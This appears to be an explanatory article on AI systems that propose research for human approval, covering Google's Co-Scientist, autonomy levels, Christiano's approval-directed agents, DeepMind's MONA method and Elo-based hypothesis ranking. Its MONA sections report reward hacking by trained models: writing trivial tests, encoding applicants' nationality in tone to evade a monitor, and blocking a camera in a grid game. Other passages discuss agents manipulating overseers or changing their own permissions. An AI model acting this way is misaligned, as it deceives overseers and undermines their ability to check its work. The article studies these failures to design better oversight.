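# AI that proposes research and people who approve it

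## What does it mean for an AI to propose research and a person to approve it?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now suggest what scientists should study, while a person decides what is done. These systems range from language models that write hypotheses for biologists to robotic laboratories that choose their next experiment. The person may pick one idea from a list, approve a set of laboratory instructions, or allow a computing job to start.

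*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case of this arrangement. Google built a system on its Gemini language models and used it to search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses across 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, the team gave the system's thirty top-ranked ideas to oncologists, who picked five to test. Three of the five drugs reduced the viability of leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

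Here, a *proposal* is a question, hypothesis, experiment or research programme that an AI puts forward and has not yet carried out. The *approver* is the person or panel who accepts, rejects or chooses among proposals. The *menu* is the set of proposals the approver sees, out of all those the system could have shown. *Approval* is a person's decision to let a proposal go ahead when they have the power to refuse it. *Execution* is carrying out the approved work, such as running code, doing an experiment or buying supplies.

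Most of the selection happens before the approver sees anything. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) distinguishes two decisions that arise when machines produce large numbers of hypotheses: how to divide the machine's effort among searches, simulations and analyses, and which small fraction of the resulting proposals to pass on to laboratories, field campaigns or human reviewers. The oncologists could veto any of the thirty drugs on their list, but they would not consider the drug ranked thirty-first, however good it was, unless they knew to ask for it.

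### Where a person can stand in a research project

A person can make decisions at five or more points in a research project: setting the goal, choosing the question, picking from a list of options, signing off the protocol and judging the result. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", doesn't specify which of these decisions the person makes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press announcement, the makers of Co-Scientist and of Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse, both emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. That description would fit both a scientist who vets every experiment and one who only reads the final write-up.

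Setting the goal means saying what the research is for. If an AI does this, people lose their say over ends, which is a loss even if the AI chooses wisely. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) compares this to an election, where a machine that could forecast the winner with certainty would not make the vote unnecessary, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. The analogy fits the choice between curing a disease and building a weapon rather well, but it is a stretch for a choice between two enzymes. For now, letting AI set the goal is mostly hypothetical. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys the field from Adam, a robot that ran its own yeast genetics experiments in the 2000s, to today's systems, and finds that they rarely decide for themselves which problems are important.

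A research question is narrower than a goal. If the goal is to treat a leukaemia, a question might be whether that leukaemia depends on a particular protein. Finding a good question can take years of experience. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, about the AI developer's automation of its own research, describes the usual career, in which new employees carry out tasks that others specify, experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

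*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes a system that proposes an objective, optimises for it, analyses the outcome and then proposes a new objective. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists accept or revise each objective before the system pursues it. In "semi-pilot" mode, they see only progress reports and results, and their comments feed into the next objective. In "autopilot" mode, nobody intervenes. A scientist who moves from co-pilot to semi-pilot saves effort but loses the chance to spot a badly framed objective before the system has spent a round working on it. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is at the opposite extreme from autopilot, because it would only explain data and answer questions that people ask.

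The oncologists picked from a menu of the AI's proposals. Without a person making that choice, the pipeline becomes a *closed loop*, in which the AI proposes, runs and interprets experiments and then proposes again with nobody in between. King puts such systems at level 3 on a scale of scientific autonomy from 0 to 5, with people still specifying the objective, the permitted actions and the boundaries. Scientists can no longer stop a particular experiment or apply knowledge that the ranking left out. That may matter little when the experiments are cheap, safe and much alike, but it matters more when a single run uses up a rare tissue sample.

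A protocol is the written list of steps for an experiment, and approving it is the last check before something irreversible happens. King points out that a false sentence from a language model is undesirable, but a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which grades AI systems for molecular research by their autonomy, counts a required check of the protocol before any instrument runs as a gate. Software can also do this check, but then no person has approved the protocol. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish the conditions that a system commands, those it actually brings about, and those its instruments measure. Because apparatus drifts, the experiment that takes place is not always the one a person approved.

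Judging the result means deciding what the data show and what to do next. An AI that interprets its own experiments will carry any misreading into its next proposals, and people end up taking its word for conclusions they could otherwise have defended themselves. OpenAI, which is automating its own research, wrote in September 2026 that its staff still choose the research priorities, pick the ideas and results worth following up, and make the final decision on whether a system is scaled up, paused or released. But they have more and more to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher at the company reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

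Making an AI more capable does not by itself remove people from any of these places. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a decision its developers make, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper sorts users into five roles, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator does most of the planning, while the observer can only watch or switch the agent off. The approver is rather passive, since the agent contacts them only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off on something consequential. The oncologists were approvers in a fuller sense, because they compared alternatives and turned most of them down.

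### Why anyone wants this arrangement

Dividing the work this way is appealing because machines can search more widely than people. Pairing 2,300 drugs with 34 cancers gives 78,200 combinations, and no panel of oncologists is going to read up on each one. King gives an older example from 1986, when Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining separate bodies of literature. No publication had connected the two directly. Such links can go unnoticed for years because nobody can read everything.

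People still choose the goals and have a chance to stop harm. They also decide how to weigh information gain, relevance to a mission, risk and cost when choosing which hypothesis to test, because a search can't settle those trade-offs. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* argues that scientists could more easily leave such judgements unstated when limited expert time kept the number of proposals small.

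If people consult an AI because it covers ground they cannot, they may be badly placed to check its proposals. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) review the criticism that developers build a system to overcome the failings of human experts and then appoint those same experts to supervise it, and that people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Feng and colleagues add that when users don't understand the material, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. But Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which human operators caught an automated system's mistakes, and they call the research results mixed.

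The case for leaving a decision to people also depends on the stage of the project. The election argument for leaving goals to people, if it works at all, works however good the AI becomes. But the argument for letting people choose among the AI's proposals holds only if they choose well, or at least stop the dangerous ones.

### Approval as a gate and approval as a training signal

Approval can do two jobs that are easily confused. It can be a gate, where the proposed work goes ahead only if a person says yes, and the AI itself doesn't change. It can also be a training signal, where developers record which proposals were accepted or refused and adjust the AI to produce more of what people accepted.

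*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI agents, recommends using the same interface for approval and feedback. The agent must wait for the user to approve, reject or modify any high-risk, irreversible or costly action. The interface also collects the user's choices between options and edits to the agent's text, which are used to improve the agent.

An approval requirement needs some protection from the agent it restricts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a tool that lets AI coding agents set up and run scientific computing jobs, with three settings. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent works freely inside the user's own project folders but needs approval to write anywhere else or submit a workflow. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The developers require approval for writing elsewhere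 because an agent that could edit its own configuration without asking might change the permissions that restrict it.

A reviewer's bias does different damage when her approval acts as a gate than when it acts as a training signal. Suppose an oncologist favors confidently written proposals. At a gate, her bias wastes a few laboratory slots. As a training signal, it teaches the system to write confidently, which makes every later menu of proposals worse, including the menus that go to colleagues who don't share her taste. If developers use the same decisions for both jobs, the gate also becomes somewhat less useful, because the system has learned what gets through. Designs that rely on approval throughout, such as the approval-directed agent, which chooses each action by how highly an overseer would rate it, are exposed to this problem at every step.

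In the leukaemia study, approval decided which proposals went ahead. Scientists can steer Co-Scientist in conversation, but Gottweis and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human and experimental feedback (training the system on people's ratings and on laboratory results) only as a future possibility. The two kinds of feedback are worth distinguishing, because a proposal's wording can affect a person's rating but not how a cell culture responds to the drug.

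### What makes approval meaningful

Approval is *meaningful* when the approver can refuse, has the relevant information, and makes decisions that track the quality of the proposals. The first two conditions resemble ones that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. They require that the supervising person have causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation to act well), self-control, and fitting intentions. These conditions describe the person and their situation, and in research an approver can meet them and still decide badly. For example, an approver can know everything known about thirty untested drugs and still not know which ones work.

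Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the oncologists know the literature and choose well, but the laboratory has already loaded its robot with five drugs and will test them whatever the oncologists decide. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that does not work. Real cases are usually less blatant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists more ordinary factors that can make intervention unworkable, including the effort it takes, the harm caused by delay and how often the person has to step in. An approver whose every refusal holds up twenty colleagues for a week may have no practical power to refuse.

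Now suppose that the oncologists can refuse, but always approve the top five drugs because the ranking has proved reliable. Their choices are good, but they look only at the order of the list, so when the ranking is wrong they will approve the mistake too. In the leukaemia study, approvers who saw only names and ranks could not have weighed the fact that binimetinib, one of the five drugs, had shown limited efficacy as a single treatment in an earlier trial with heavily pretreated patients, or that the system was proposing it for a different use, as an early treatment for patients who had not yet had chemotherapy.

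Finally, suppose the oncologists can refuse proposals and have every file, but choose no better than if they had picked five drugs at random. Perhaps the files lack the information needed to tell which drugs work, or perhaps the oncologists favour drugs they have prescribed before. Inattention can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Poor judgement is harder to see from outside than a stop button that doesn't work, because approvers who read, deliberate and turn down twenty-five of thirty proposals look careful even if they choose badly.

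Approvers can test their power to refuse by refusing a proposal, and anyone can check their information by looking at what they received. Checking whether they approve the better proposals requires outcomes for both the accepted and the rejected ones. The oncologists chose five of the thirty drugs, and three of the five succeeded in the laboratory. This alone doesn't show good judgement, because the laboratory didn't test the other twenty-five. If most of the thirty would have worked, a random draw would have done about as well. Checking this would require laboratory time for drugs the oncologists had turned down.

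## How do approval-directed designs work?

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI could choose each action by predicting how highly a particular person would rate it. He called such a system an *approval-directed agent* and the person its *overseer*. In most designs for capable AI, the system instead searches for actions that bring about a result someone has specified.

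The original description, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, has two characters, a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. (Arbital was a website for explanations of mathematics and AI safety.) For every available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote the rule more compactly. The agent picks

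a* = argmaxₐ V(a)

where V(a) is how good the human operator would consider action a to be, upon reflection, and "argmax" means the action for which V is highest. The words "upon reflection" matter because Hugh doesn't normally rate anything. Arthur works from a prediction of what Hugh would say.

### Two ways to choose next year's experiments

Suppose a leukaemia laboratory can afford one plan of experiments next year and has an AI to choose it. An agent that maximises an outcome needs a utility function, U, which gives a number to each possible outcome. Suppose the developers set U to the number of drugs that pass the laboratory's cell test during the year. The agent predicts the result of each possible plan, scores it with U and chooses the plan with the highest score. With the invented figures below, it would choose to lower the test's pass mark.

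| Plan for next year | Drugs expected to pass (U) | Rating the director would give (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Test close relatives of drugs that already work | 2 | 0.7 |
| Study an obscure protein that nobody has linked to the disease | 4 | 0.3 |
| Lower the pass mark, then test anything | 15 | 0 |

An approval-directed agent starts from the same list of plans and may make the same predictions. It then estimates how the laboratory's director would rate each plan if she understood the situation and had a few hours to think. She would give zero to the plan to lower the pass mark, because it produces no new medicine, so the agent tests relatives of known drugs instead. A plan's consequences still count, but only those she would foresee when rating it.

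The developers could repair U by fixing the pass mark, but the agent might then plan to test each drug fifty times and report the best run. The developers would have to rule that out too. The director only has to recognise each trick when she considers the plan, even if she hadn't thought of it beforehand.

But the approval-directed agent also passes over the obscure protein, which on these figures would have produced twice as many drugs. Christiano accepts that his rule has this drawback. When Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which aren't always actually good. In Christiano's account, whichever of the two is weaker limits the quality of the decisions, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both.

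How Hugh assigns ratings also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and going round has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should rate risky behaviour lower, or give ratings that reflect how bad each possible outcome is. If a needless detour gets 0.999 and driving onto a bridge that collapses gets 0, the detour's expected rating is slightly above 0.999, so Arthur goes round. Our director would need to take the same care with an experiment that has a small chance of using up the last sample from a patient.

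### What the overseer no longer has to specify

Christiano's main argument for the design is that judging an action is far easier than judging a future. Scoring outcomes properly means judging how good a whole possible future is, and that future may last billions of years and contain societies very unlike ours. He thinks this would require us to become much wiser and to settle what we value. To rate an action well enough to guide an AI, the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond, and the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence, without finding out where the diamond actually is.

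The design also leaves less fixed in advance. An approval-directed agent will change its reasoning, or even its overseer, if its current overseer would approve of the change, whereas an AI with the wrong goal may never correct it. Christiano applies the same logic to shutdown. Even if the agent predicts that it could serve its user better by staying on, it shuts down if the user would rate shutting down more highly.

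He also expects mistakes to show early and do little harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves half-heartedly, and someone notices. He thinks a misspecified goal is worse because it gives the system a motive to hide the problem. His argument is convincing for work done in short steps with visible results, such as writing code, where many of an agent's mistakes show within minutes. But if an agent spent a year running experiments on the wrong protein, people might not notice the mistake until the year was over, and even then they might blame bad luck.

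Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the mistakes would be so mild, as Christiano reports in a comment on another Arbital post. The agent has only a learned model of V. From examples, that model might learn the rule that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, with a slightly wrong notion of utility. The rule could fit the routine cases. In an unusual case, it might favour something irreversible, such as killing the users, because that would maximise utility as the model defines it.

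Christiano thinks this would look to a human like a comically bad prediction of what a human would approve of, and that it is pretty easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that kill them. In the post, he describes the right interpretation of human preferences as surrounded by a "massive crater" of good-enough ones. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and he expects this behavior to eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

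The reply works well for the example of killing the user, which is a very easy case, but it is weaker for research. A model of our director might learn that she approves of plans resembling those that led to publications. This would fit most of her past decisions, but the agent would then propose publishable trivia that she would have turned down if asked. Because the error isn't absurd, she might take a while to spot it.

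### Building up from a weaker agent

Approval-directed designs require an overseer who can follow what the agent proposes. In the same Arbital post, Christiano writes that such designs share the drawback of having only as much foresight as the user, who must be roughly the AI's intellectual peer. He means "peer" loosely, since a person can take a few days to understand and evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. But if people can't see how an action helps them, the agent doesn't take it.

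He has several reasons for thinking that an overseer can keep up. Because the rating is hypothetical, it can reflect far more thought than anyone could give it in practice, with help from assistants and powerful computers. The overseer can also rate small decisions instead of large ones. For example, Hugh might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, not its final move. Hugh's ability limits each choice, but if he (hypothetically) thinks hard about billions of them, the whole system can be much smarter than he is.

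Christiano's other answer is to start with a weak agent and an unaided overseer and to strengthen both together. In our laboratory, the first agent might only suggest which of ten similar drugs to test, and the director could check its suggestions herself. Once she trusted it, she could use it to look up the evidence behind whole experiments proposed by a stronger agent. With the second agent's help, she could then oversee a third that plans a year of research. According to Christiano, an agent can contribute to the next stage by advising Hugh on how to define a better overseer, helping him while he rates actions, or overseeing its own successor.

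This works only if each overseer approves of moving to a more capable one and recognises a real improvement. Small steps make both easier because people can predict the effects of small changes better than those of large ones. But a blind spot can pass from one stage to the next. If the literature-checking agent never notices contaminated cell lines, the director may approve a successor that proposes experiments on them.

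Christiano himself raises a further difficulty. For the agent to learn from examples of approval, people must actually do some of the reflecting, which he expects to mean something like a week's work by humans with existing AI systems. He calls it a big open question whether that would inform them well enough to evaluate the agent's decisions. Critique and debate between AI systems are two ways to inform them better.

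### Predicting approval and chasing it

An agent that searches for the highest-rated action is in effect also searching for the overseer's mistakes. If our director overrates plans that use a fashionable technique, this hardly matters when she compares three plans, but when an AI searches a million, the highest-rated plan may well be one whose main merit is that it uses the technique.

How much harm a director's rating errors do depends on what the errors are like. If her ratings correlate 0.5 with the true quality of plans, and both follow bell curves, the plan she rates highest out of ten will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations better than a typical plan. The one she rates highest out of a thousand will be about 1.6 better. Its rating will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so half of its apparent merit is error, but searching more widely still helps. If she would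 greatly overrate a few plans, however, a wide search will find them, and beyond some point more searching makes the chosen plan worse.

In a related reply to Christiano, Ryan Carey granted that actions near the good-enough ones might also be good, so long as the agent draws them from the range of things people actually do. An agent that optimises leaves that range and can take extreme actions nobody foresaw. One alternative, *quantilization*, is to sample at random from the better-rated part of a distribution of ordinary actions. Designers have to choose the distribution and the cut-off, and the method is awkward for research because scientists often want something other than an ordinary proposal from the AI.

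Christiano discusses a worse version of the problem on Arbital. If the agent learns from ratings by real people, training will select for proposals that earn high ratings, possibly including some that distort people's judgement just by being viewed. He notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

Part of his answer is a distinction between predicting approval and bringing it about. An agent that tries to collect as many high ratings as possible over time has a reason to flatter the director, or to take over the form on which she enters her scores, since doing so will raise her later ratings. An approval-directed agent has no such reason, because the effect on her later ratings doesn't count in the action's favour. It estimates that she would rate taking over the form very low, so it does something else. Arbital describes an agent, Arthur, that makes no effort to manipulate the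 judgements of its overseer, Hugh, and acts on a prediction of what Hugh will say, if he says anything at all.

An approval-directed design addresses manipulation as a long-term plan, but not a plan that looks better than it is. If a proposal would fool the director even after hours of thought, the agent will accurately predict that she would rate it highly, and will choose it.

For that case, Christiano proposes applying the rule inside the agent too. Arthur would take each step of reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for proposals that fool him. An agent built this way wouldn't look for errors in the ratings, but it might still come across some, and Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning as well as a plan. Christiano considered probably the most important question to follow up to be whether anyone can make an intelligent approval-directed agent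 without goal-directed behaviour on the inside.

### MONA, a version that researchers have trained

Christiano's posts contain no experiments. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method modifies reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers give a system rewards for what it does and adjust it to earn more. It is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, where the system earns a high reward by doing something its developers would not want, and in particular hacks that need several steps, none of which earns extra reward alone.

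In ordinary RL, training pushes the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + E[the sum of all later rewards]

where r is the reward for the present step, E is an expected value, and later rewards may count for somewhat less. Under MONA the agent maximises only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. She has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

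In the laboratory, ordinary RL would reward the agent's March work for whatever happened by December, even if the agent had made the December test easier to pass. MONA sets the reward for that work in March, before the December results are known. The agent can still learn to work towards good results in December, but only by taking steps that the director expects to help.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a small theorem that an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the present state, its immediate reward and the approval it gets for this step. This removes the motive to act now in order to manipulate later rewards but, as the paper acknowledges, leaves the motive to make the present action look good to the rater.

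The MONA paper tested the method in three settings designed to make reward hacking easy to provoke and see. Its main comparison gave MONA and ordinary RL the same rewards. The only difference was whether earlier steps were also trained on rewards from later steps.

In the first setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. This is roughly the lowered pass mark from the table. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. It earned less reward in training but did better on independent tests that neither model had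 seen. The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer because it already coded too well for training to improve it.

The second setting used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary RL model scored nearly 1 because it had learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones with the same finances, and to use that tone when it decided. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not change its decisions.

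The team also accidentally ran a version that rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary RL model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The loan result is therefore good evidence that ordinary RL produces hacks spread over two steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide them.

The third setting is a toy game in which an agent on a four-by-four grid should push one box into a hole, after which a camera sees the box and ends the game. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data that the Google DeepMind team released. Agents trained with ordinary RL hacked the game this way in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA never hacked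 it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures describe the original training runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried MONA on a grid agent that initially always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. Results from a fourth setting, in which two agents could have colluded in a series of auctions, were inconclusive because ordinary RL never converged on collusion.

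### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary RL agent, since it isn't maximising the total. That was the desired result in the loan setting, but in other settings it could mean losing something valuable. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. A human overseer rating the move in advance would have marked it down, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it. The obscure protein in the table might likewise be a brilliant choice or a waste of a year, and the director can't tell which. For current systems, the researchers recommend more monitoring for reward hacking instead of MONA.

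An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true value of letting an expert finish the task after the agent's action, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert would alone. The agent looks for a better next step than the expert would take and relies on the expert's foresight for the later steps. This result is somewhat more optimistic than Christiano's remark about the weaker of the two parties, but it assumes perfect training and an overseer who estimates those values accurately.

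To test less accurate overseers in the grid world, the researchers added random noise to the approval signal. They could usually still find a planning horizon (the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards) at which the agent did the task without hacking. With very noisy approval, though, the agent hacked more than it did with no approval at all. An agent with no approval signal needed a longer horizon to do the task.

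Approval-directed designs also restrict what the overseer may look at. In one loan experiment, the researchers computed approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and recording the result. The reward hacking came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. The researchers rank possible sources of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help if she finished the job herself. At the other end is an overseer who waits for the real result and scores that, which is ordinary RL. Even with a prediction market, the overseer might approve a hack without understanding it, because traders could notice the nationality coded in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and bid the price up.

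Approving proposals in advance is awkward for science, where results are normally the best check on a proposal because they don't depend on its wording. But an agent that learns from the results of a long project has an incentive to make those results look good. Approval in advance removes that incentive, though a well-written proposal can still mislead the director.

It is also unclear how well the method works with a realistic overseer. The approval signal in the grid world came from a computed ideal solution. Heath replaced it with a learned overseer, made of two classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to be intended behaviour or hacking. The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. But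 an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence so far. The classifiers were also trained on examples of hacking, whereas the appeal of MONA is that it should work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack.

### When the action is a whole research agenda

So far the director has been approving a year of experiments at most. An AI might also propose a programme for the next five or ten years, and she could rate that as a single action.

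MONA would do little for her. It prevents hacks that spread over several steps, and an agenda that she approves as a whole is one step. If the second project subtly defines success in a way that the fifth will easily meet, the hack is inside the proposal, and she has to find it by reading. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. In the blog post that accompanies *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah base their case for the method on two assumptions, that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that a hack within a single action usually does less damage. Neither assumption is safe when a single action commits a laboratory for a decade.

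She could approve the agenda one experiment at a time. The agent's training would then give it no incentive to use this year's experiments to make her more receptive to next year's. But the long-range direction would come from her own foresight, and a programme that only makes sense in its third year would never begin unless it was explained to her at the start. This trade-off may be worthwhile, but it means that the agenda is largely hers, with the AI supplying good next steps.

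Christiano's argument that actions are easier to judge than futures also weakens as the action gets larger. He raises this problem himself on Arbital, noting that a chess player can have preferences about a move, about winning the game or about living a fulfilling life, and that it isn't clear at what scale the approach stops being robust to errors. To rate a ten-year agenda, the director has to predict where her field will be in ten years. To have the same information as the AI, she might have to absorb most of the literature it drew on.

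A reader of the MONA blog post asked whether this kind of training would simply produce actions that look good to the judges and accomplish nothing. One of the paper's authors gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the wrong link, but she would then see the mistake and approve going back. Another reader suggested that the method is worthless where judging an idea is harder than having one, because the overseer is then working on her own. Research agendas seem close to that case. An AI can write a plausible one in minutes, and four years of experiments can't be undone like a wrong click.

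In Christiano's basic design, the overseer, Hugh, is usually absent, and the agent, Arthur, acts on a prediction of what he would approve. A research director in Hugh's position would have no opportunity to say no. For high-stakes decisions, Christiano recommends on Arbital that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him in person even when Arthur already knows what he wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it is wrong about that. A laboratory chooses its research agenda rarely enough that this would add almost no work. The director could then refuse a proposal, but the agent would have picked it, out of everything it could have proposed, because she was likely to say yes.

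## How do current systems rank hypotheses for scientists to choose from?

A research director who receives a single plan can only accept it, refuse it or send it back. A ranked list lets her compare ideas, and one that sounds convincing alone may look weak next to four others. Google's Co-Scientist, which produced the leukaemia list, gives scientists a ranked list. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system works and reports the results of expert ratings and laboratory tests of its ideas. This preprint came out fifteen months before the *Nature* paper, and its figures can differ slightly from the published ones. For example, the number of cancer types is 33 in the preprint and 34 in *Nature*.

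### One run, from the goal to the list

A run starts when a scientist types in a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. She can also state preferences and constraints, such as which techniques her laboratory has. For the drug search, Google's team asked the system to explain how each drug works, which cancers it might treat and why, and what earlier research had found. The system turns the goal into criteria that its later steps use to judge ideas. By default, an idea should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe.

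The system then runs six "agents", each the same language model (Gemini 2.0 in the preprint) with its own instructions. A Supervisor agent divides the computing time among them.

The *Generation* agent writes the first hypotheses. It builds on papers it finds online, or it simulates a discussion in which experts propose ideas, criticise them and settle on an improved one. The *Reflection* agent reviews each hypothesis as a journal's referee would. It discards the plainly flawed ones in a quick check without web access, then compares the rest with published work in a fuller review. In the most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately to tell fatal errors from fixable ones.

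The *Ranking* agent runs a tournament among the surviving ideas. The *Proximity* agent measures how alike they are, which lets the system remove duplicates and pair similar ideas in the tournament. The *Evolution* agent writes new versions of the leading ideas by combining them, simplifying them or deliberately moving away from them. Each new version enters the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis.

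The *Meta-review* agent finds recurring criticisms in the reviews and debates and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. For example, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, would have to pass from the blood into the brain. If one review in ten overlooks this, the agent can make sure every later review covers it. The agent also summarises the leading ideas for the scientist, in the format of a grant application if she wants.

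During a run, the scientist can change the goal, review ideas herself or enter her own hypothesis in the tournament. Doing so influences the list she later chooses from. The ranking may then partly reflect her own opinions, so she shouldn't treat a high rank as independent support for them.

### How a debate becomes a rating

The Ranking agent compares two ideas at a time. For leading ideas, the model is prompted to simulate a panel of experts who discuss the pair for three to five turns, or ten at most. The panel considers each idea's likely correctness, usefulness, level of detail, originality and weaknesses, then names the better one. Lower-ranked ideas get a single comparison without a debate.

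Each result changes the two ideas' *Elo ratings*. An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, and chess players were the first to use it. Before a match, the standard formula turns the difference between the two ratings into an expected result for one of the ideas:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R) / 400))

Here R is the idea's own rating and Q is its opponent's. E is roughly the idea's chance of winning, so two ideas with equal ratings each have an E of 0.5. After the match, the idea's rating becomes

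R + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating.

Co-Scientist gives every new idea a rating of 1200. If a new proposal to treat leukaemia with a statin is matched against an established proposal rated 1400, its expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. The size of the rating change also depends on a constant, K, set here to 32 for illustration, a common value in chess. If the new proposal wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while the established one falls to 1376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, to 1192, and its opponent rises to 1408. An upset therefore moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result does. After many matches, scientists see the ideas ranked by rating.

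Each match moves rating points from the losing idea to the winning one, so an Elo rating only describes how an idea did against the others in its tournament. If every drug in the tournament were useless, one of them would still come out on top. The formula also assumes that ideas can be ordered from weak to strong. But a cautious idea might beat a bold one because it is easier to test, the bold one might beat a third because it is more original, and the third might beat the cautious one because it is more detailed. No set of ratings can represent that cycle. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has such limitations but consider it a good enough guide to relative rank.

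New and high-ranking ideas get priority for matches, which is a sensible use of limited computing time. But an idea that loses its first few matches may have little chance to recover, because its later matches are fewer and shorter. This seems most likely to hurt strange proposals whose point becomes clear only after a long discussion.

The system excludes ideas it judges unsafe from the tournament. It also rejects unsafe research goals, and in a preliminary test it correctly handled all 1,200 deliberately harmful goals. The system logs these decisions, so an auditor could review them later, but a scientist reading the list sees no sign that anything is missing. If the filter wrongly removed a legitimate study of a toxin along with ideas for making the toxin more potent, she wouldn't know to ask for the study.

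### What a high rating is evidence of

The team tested the ratings on the hardest subset of GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with known answers. They entered each question as a research goal, sorted the system's answers into bands of 50 Elo points and measured the accuracy of each band. Accuracy tended to rise with the rating, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. Because some questions are easier than others, the team also measured the difficulty of the questions in each band by having Gemini 2.0 answer each one 32 times without the rest of the system.

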